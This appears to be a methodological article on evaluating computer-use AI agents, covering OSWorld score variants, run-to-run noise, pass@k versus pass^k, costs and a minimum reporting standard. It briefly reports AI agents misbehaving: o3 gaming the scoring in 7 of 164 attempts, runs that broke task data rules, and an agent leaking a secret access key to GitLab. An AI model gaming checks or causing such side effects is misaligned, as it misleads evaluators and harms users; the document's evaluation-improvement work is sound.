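Whether Sai was the best agent at the time also depends on the measure. Its partial score was higher than Opus 5's 70.6%. But Snorkel AI's lower entry for Opus 5 lists a binary completion rate of 31.4%, so Opus 5 may have finished slightly more tasks than Sai. Simular's post compares Sai's binary score with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 but gives none for Opus 5, and Anthropic hadn't yet published one.

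Simular later tested Sai on OSWorld 2.1 and reported a partial score of 77.3% and binary completion of 41.7%. It also reported a partial score of 79.4% "counting repeated runs", but didn't explain how it counted them. If it used the best result for each repeated task, 79.4% is closer to pass@k than to an average-run score.

Leaderboards differ in which measure they put first. Epoch AI charts binary completion and keeps the partial score in its downloadable data. Steel.dev ranks by partial score because it separates agents better when they finish few tasks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rises from 33.9% at medium effort to 41.5% at maximum effort, which suggests that the extra reasoning helps. Its binary completion falls from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one task.

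A developer who wants to detect small improvements has good reason to prefer the partial score, but binary completion is more useful to a buyer who needs finished expense claims.

### How these effects compare with run-to-run noise

The following cases all involve the same model or agent with two different published figures. The last column is the difference in percentage points.

| Main difference | Model and benchmark | Two scores | Difference |
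| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harness | Claude Mythos Preview, OSWorld-Verified | 79.6%, 85.4% | 5.8 |
| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld-Verified | 72.5%, 78.5% | 6.0 |
| Task files | Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 | 70.6%, 75.4% | 4.8 |
| Task files | Claude Fable 5, OSWorld 2.0 | 66.1%, 72.9% | 6.8 |
| Task subset and release | GPT-5.6 Sol, OSWorld 2.0 | 62.6%, 65.7% | 3.1 |
| Tester | Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0 | 70.6%, 68.3% | 2.3 |
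| Tester | Claude Fable 5, OSWorld-Verified | 85.0%, 86.0% | 1.0 |
| Tester | Claude Opus 4.8, OSWorld 2.0 | 55.7%, 54.8% | 0.9 |
| Partial or binary | Sai, OSWorld 2.0 | 73.0%, 28.25% | 44.8 |

On OSWorld-Verified, the single-run scores of two equally good agents will rarely differ by more than about 4 points, and their five-run averages will rarely differ by more than about 2. The harness revisions changed scores by more than either margin.

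The noise in OSWorld 2.0's partial scores is less certain. If their run-to-run standard deviation is 2.3 points, as estimated earlier for binary completion, two five-run averages would need to differ by about 2.9 points to be distinguishable from noise. The increases of 4.8 and 6.8 points after the task changes are well above that threshold, but Fable 5.1's 2.5-point lead over Opus 5 on the same files is slightly below it.

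The three differences between testers are small enough to be due to chance, and for Claude Fable 5 the official result is higher than Anthropic's own. They are not evidence that laboratories inflate scores simply by running the tests themselves. But there are only three cases, all involving Anthropic, so they can't rule out that possibility.

More runs would not remove the larger differences, so the order of a mixed leaderboard is hard to trust. On Steel.dev's OSWorld 2.0 list, Sai, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon hold second to sixth place, with partial scores from 73.0% down to 69.2%. These entries are within 3.8 points of each other, but they include three companies' models and one agent framework, results on full and offline task sets, a five-run average and a best of three. Opus 5's score rose by more than 3.8 points when Anthropic re-ran it on the revised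 tasks.

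## What a good report contains

Developers would clear up much of the confusion on mixed leaderboards by publishing a page of settings and a file of results with each score. The figure that matters most depends on the reader's decision.

### Which measure suits which decision

A report can compute several measures from the same repeated runs. Jarmak advises choosing the one whose definition of failure is closest to failure in actual use.

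For an agent that works unattended, the measure to report is pass^k. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it acts alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews every result, but unacceptable if nobody does.

A sensible k is the number of times a job runs before someone checks it. An agent with a 95% chance of filing a daily report correctly has a 77% chance of filing every report correctly over a five-day week, and a 36% chance over 20 working days.

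High reliability takes many runs to demonstrate. An agent with a true success rate of 74% still has about a 5% chance of completing a task ten times in a row. To rule out a success rate below 95% with 95% confidence, testers need 59 successes in a row. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, sets a far stricter standard, which is a chance of about 1 in 100,000 of damaging an existing service. Demonstrating that with the same confidence would take about 300,000 runs without damage.

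Pass^k also treats all failures alike and doesn't count harm done during a successful run. *ANI-Gamut* therefore records separately whether each run succeeded and whether it damaged anything. *OSWorld 2.0* checks some desktop tasks for harmful side effects, and describes an agent that leaked a secret access key when it pushed a project to the code-hosting site GitLab. A report on an unattended agent should list runs that caused harm separately.

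Pass@k suits work that a user can easily check and undo, as long as the report also gives the cost. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay experiments, keeping the best of three attempts reliably produced a better program, even though three runs per agent were too few to rank the agents. The researchers first rejected attempts that broke the task's data rules. Only ten of 312 runs did so, but they included the seven highest scores, so a user who kept the top score without checking for violations could easily have chosen one that broke the rules.

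Dong and colleagues recommend reporting the cost per attempt and the cost per verified success, including the cost of checking. The table gives a rough cost per success, excluding checking, which is each agent's cost per task on OSWorld 2.0 divided by its binary completion rate.

| Agent | Cost per attempt | Binary completion | Cost per completed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | $72.40 | 20.6% | $351 |
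| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | 13.0% | $196 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | $33.60 | 18.2% | $185 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | 4.6% | $52 |

MiniMax M3 completed only five of the 108 tasks, and more attempts might not complete the others, so it may be less of a bargain than it looks. A user would also have to check about 22 attempts for every success.

Someone choosing between two models for general use needs the average score over runs with its standard error, preferably from a task-by-task comparison. Pass@k and pass^k are less suitable as the main score because they can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

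Safety testers often want to know whether a model can do something dangerous at all. Pass@k with a generous budget suits this question because an attacker may need only one success, and underestimating the model is more dangerous than overestimating it. For example, OpenAI reported pass@12 on hacking challenges in system cards for its o-series models. RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on AI research tasks, uses the best score from several attempts under different time budgets.

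A report should state how many attempts were made for every score of zero. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its true success probability could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker with another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Cheating can inflate a score. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 had gamed the scoring in 7 of 164 attempts on one set of tasks. Counting those attempts would have put its score well above expert performance. Under pass@k, a single false success passes a task, so someone should read the successful runs before drawing conclusions from them.

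### The minimum report

A report with the following ten items would serve all these readers.

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| Benchmark version, exact tasks and any model used for grading | Readers compare different tests. Claude Opus 5 gained 4.8 points when Anthropic reran it on revised task files. |
| Number of full runs and how the testers combined them | A lucky run looks like an average. With Agent S3's level of noise, the best of five is about 1.7 points too high. |
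| Average with its standard error | Readers take small gaps for real differences. |
| Pass@k and pass^k, with k and the number of runs per task | An agent that always completes the same half of the tasks looks identical to one with an even chance at every task. |
| Scores at several step budgets | The choice of budget can decide the ranking. GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 26.4 points at 150 steps and 0.4 at 500. |
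| Definition of a step | Readers can't tell whether a limit is tight. Muse Spark 1.1 averaged 26 responses per task but 146 actions. |
| Harness, token limit and reasoning effort | A better harness looks like a better model. Claude Mythos Preview gained 5.8 points after harness changes. |
| Who ran the test | Readers can't tell whether a developer tuned the set-up for its own model. |
| Cost | A system that makes ten attempts and picks one looks like a better model. |
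| Result of every run on every task, with recordings | Nobody else can compare agents task by task or find grading mistakes. |

Some papers already do parts of this well. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), a paper on how agents manage long histories, names the exact OSWorld 2.0 release it used. It also lists by number the 40 tasks in its smaller experiments, so another team could test the same ones.

An exact task list matters most when testers edit the tasks. Google DeepMind evaluated its Gemini 2.5 computer-use model on WebVoyager, a set of 643 web tasks. Many of the tasks contained dates that had passed, so Google DeepMind updated the dates and removed tasks that were still impossible, leaving 559. It warns that self-reported results on this benchmark are hard to compare because testers run it at different times and exclude different tasks.

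The same document is a good example of how to describe a harness. For the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, it gives the full system prompt and lists the actions that Google DeepMind removed or added. For another web benchmark, it explains that the testers disabled the search action because the benchmark's rules forbid it.

A good report also names the grading model. *LongHorizon-Harness* used the same Qwen model as the grader, the simulated user and the model behind the agent it tested. A model may miss mistakes that it would make itself. Model-based grading accounts for only a small part of the score, which limits this problem, but overly helpful answers from the simulated user could affect the rest as well.

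If a developer publishes only one thing besides the headline score, it should be the result of every run on every task. Readers can use these results to calculate the average, its standard error, and pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of runs. They can also compare the agent with another agent task by task.

Recordings should include screenshots, because without them the two models in Dong and colleagues' audit found about 40% fewer cases of wrongly rejected work. Recordings also show why an agent failed. In 29.5% of the genuine failures in that audit, the agent repeated an action that had no effect, in one case clicking the same button 27 times. A simple program could flag many of these cases by searching for repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged.

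### One result written two ways

The following agent and all its figures are invented. Its developer could announce the result like this:

> Agent Q scores 80.9% on OSWorld.

A full report of the same test would look like this:

| Item | Agent Q (invented figures) |
| --- | --- |
| Benchmark | OSWorld-Verified, task files of 1 November 2026, 361 tasks without Google Drive, evaluators unchanged |
| Runs | Five full runs, averaged, with no selection among attempts |
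| Average | 79.1%, with a standard error of 0.5 points on these tasks and 1.9 on new tasks of the same kind |
| Individual full runs | 77.8%, 78.4%, 78.9%, 79.5%, 80.9% |
| Pass@5 and pass^5 | 87.5% and 68.7%, from five runs per task |
| Step budgets | 52.3% at 15 steps, 75.6% at 50 and 79.1% at 100, all calculated from the 100-step runs; 4% of attempts reached the limit |
| Definition of a step | One model response, containing up to five actions |
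| Harness | Developer's own, with public code; keeps the last 20 screenshots; the prompt doesn't mention the step limit |
| Model settings | High reasoning effort, up to 32,000 output tokens per response |
| Tester | The developer; the benchmark's maintainers got 78.1% in one further full run with the same code |
| Cost | $0.60 per attempt, $0.76 per completed task, $1,083 for all five runs |
| Technical failures | Three attempts failed to start; the testers repeated them under a rule set in advance |
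| Data | Results and recordings of all 1,805 attempts |

The 80.9% in the announcement is Agent Q's best score from five full runs, 1.8 points above their average of 79.1%. A rival that averaged 80% over five equally noisy runs would appear to trail Agent Q in the announcement, even though its average would be 0.9 points higher, a gap too small to show which agent is better.

A company that wants to leave Agent Q unattended would look at its pass^5 of 68.7%. The agent failed at least once on 113 tasks. It never completed 45 and completed the other 68 only sometimes. The company could check in the data file whether those 113 tasks include the kind of work it would give the agent.

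### Where published guidelines disagree

XLANG Lab's rules for the official OSWorld-Verified leaderboard mainly guard against altered tests. Developers must let the maintainers run their agent or, if they belong to a trusted institution, share their monitoring data and recordings. They must also agree to publish the agent's code, but they don't have to give the public access to the model behind it. XLANG Lab wanted central testing because some people had modified tasks to get higher scores and because the speed of the test machine could affect results.

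These rules don't require repeated runs, so a verified score can still be due to luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* recommends running each task several times, reporting pass@k alongside pass^k, and calculating beforehand how many runs the comparison needs.

Rabanser and colleagues also vary the test conditions by rewording the instructions, making tools fail at random and changing data formats. They evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks, neither of them a desktop benchmark, with five runs per task. They found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although accuracy had risen considerably.

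Testers can run an agent under fixed conditions, as XLANG Lab tries to do, and also under varied ones, as long as they report the results separately. The fixed runs measure the agent's own inconsistency, and the varied runs measure how well it copes with change. Dong and colleagues suggest generating the changes from a recorded random seed so that other testers can reproduce them exactly.

The guidelines also differ on what counts as reliable. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as the average over tasks of:

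(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 for a task that the agent always completes or always fails, and 0 for one that it completes half the time. An agent that always completes six tasks out of ten and never completes the other four gets a perfect consistency score, but its pass^k is 60%. Rabanser and colleagues separate consistency from ability because an agent that fails on a known set of tasks is easier to manage than one that could fail anywhere. A buyer who needs the work finished still needs to know the agent's pass^k.

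The consistency score also depends on the number of runs. Testers have to use the observed success rate in place of *p*, and with few runs that rate tends to be too close to 0 or 1. For Agent S3 with GPT-5, the true score is about 0.68, but five runs per task would give 0.74 on average and two runs would give 0.84. Consistency scores can therefore be compared only when they come from the same number of runs.

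Researchers also disagree about whether to combine the measures. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one score, but leave out safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps every measure separate and requires testers to set minimum acceptable results before they start. Dong and colleagues keep the success rate as the main figure and add a diagnosis of each failure, but their list of basic requirements doesn't include repeated runs.

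The safest way to decide whether to deploy an agent is to use separate measures, with a minimum for each set in advance. A combined score can hide a weakness in one area behind a strength in another, and people who set the minimums after seeing the results may choose ones that their preferred agent passes.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is for people who build benchmarks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka say such checklists are needed because flaws in tasks or scoring can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so a true 30% could appear as 60%. Repeated runs would not reveal this error. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists cost beside accuracy, but XLANG Lab's submission rules don't require cost to be reported.

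### How to afford repeated runs

Most items in the minimum report add almost no cost once a run is finished, but repeated runs are expensive. *OSWorld 2.0* estimates that one full run costs between about $260 with MiniMax M3 and $8,200 with Claude Opus 4.8 taking one action per step, so five would cost between about $1,300 and $41,000. The higher figure is affordable for a laboratory launching a frontier model but not for many university groups.

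Cost is a weaker excuse for not repeating runs on the original benchmark, where five full runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5 cost about $1,300. Some newer models are much cheaper.

Running fewer tasks more often to save money makes the score a less precise estimate of how the agent would do on new tasks. Suppose testers can afford 108 attempts on OSWorld 2.0 with an agent that completes 20% of tasks. They could try all 108 tasks once or 27 tasks four times. At the noise level assumed earlier for this benchmark, the standard error on the tested tasks is about 2.3 points either way, because the number of attempts is the same. The standard error for new tasks is 3.8 points with 108 tasks and 6.6 points with 27.

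Running an agent several times on a small subset of tasks is useful for measuring how often it repeats its successes, but poor for ranking models. Testers should draw the subset at random before they see any results, since otherwise they could favour tasks that suit their agent.

Testers waste fewer runs if they repeat only the tasks whose results vary from run to run. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests extra runs where results vary or mistakes matter more. But the way testers choose the tasks can bias the score.

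The worst method is to rerun only the failures. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task and the testers count a success on either try, its expected score is 96%, which is its pass@2. If they instead average the two results whenever they rerun the task, the expected score is still 88%.

Rerunning only the tasks with mixed results looks fairer but is also biased. Suppose testers run every task twice, run any task with one success and one failure three more times, and score each task by its average result. A task with a 90% success probability would get an expected score of 94%, and one with a 10% probability would get 6%. The extra runs improve the estimate when the first two results differ, but tasks on which the agent was lucky or unlucky twice get no extra runs to correct their scores.

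Testers can avoid this bias by using earlier data, excluded from the score, to choose which tasks to repeat. They then fix the number of runs for each task in advance, average the results within each task, and weight all tasks equally. For Agent S3, five new runs of each of the 159 tasks with mixed results and one run of each other task would take 997 runs instead of 1,805, a reduction of 45%. A new model may vary on different tasks, so the reduction could be smaller, and testers could calculate pass^5 only for the tasks with five runs.

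Shared recordings reduce costs by letting many people study the same runs. Dong and colleagues audited 150 attempts without running any agents. Xie and colleagues publish the recordings of all verified OSWorld results, so researchers can also correct some old verdicts if an evaluator turns out to be faulty.

Recordings can't show what the agent would have done on another attempt. Publishing them can also spoil a benchmark if the solutions end up in training data or an agent finds them online during a test.

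Third-party testing moves the cost to someone else and can make comparisons fairer. For Google DeepMind's 2025 evaluation, the company Browserbase tested computer-use models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI with the same harness and web tasks, accessing the websites on the same day. But a shared harness may suit some models better than others, so the results measure performance in that harness, not necessarily the best each model can do. Independent testers don't always repeat their runs either, and they didn't for most of the entries in Yutori's copy of the official OSWorld-Verified results.

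Many teams could afford a combination of these methods. The developer could make one full run of OSWorld 2.0, and an independent tester could make another with the same harness and settings. Running 40 tasks, chosen at random beforehand, three more times would give five runs of each of those tasks for estimating pass^5. With GPT-5.5, this would cost about $8,600, compared with $13,800 for five full runs. The average score would come from the two full runs, and the tasks whose results changed between them would show how noisy that average is.
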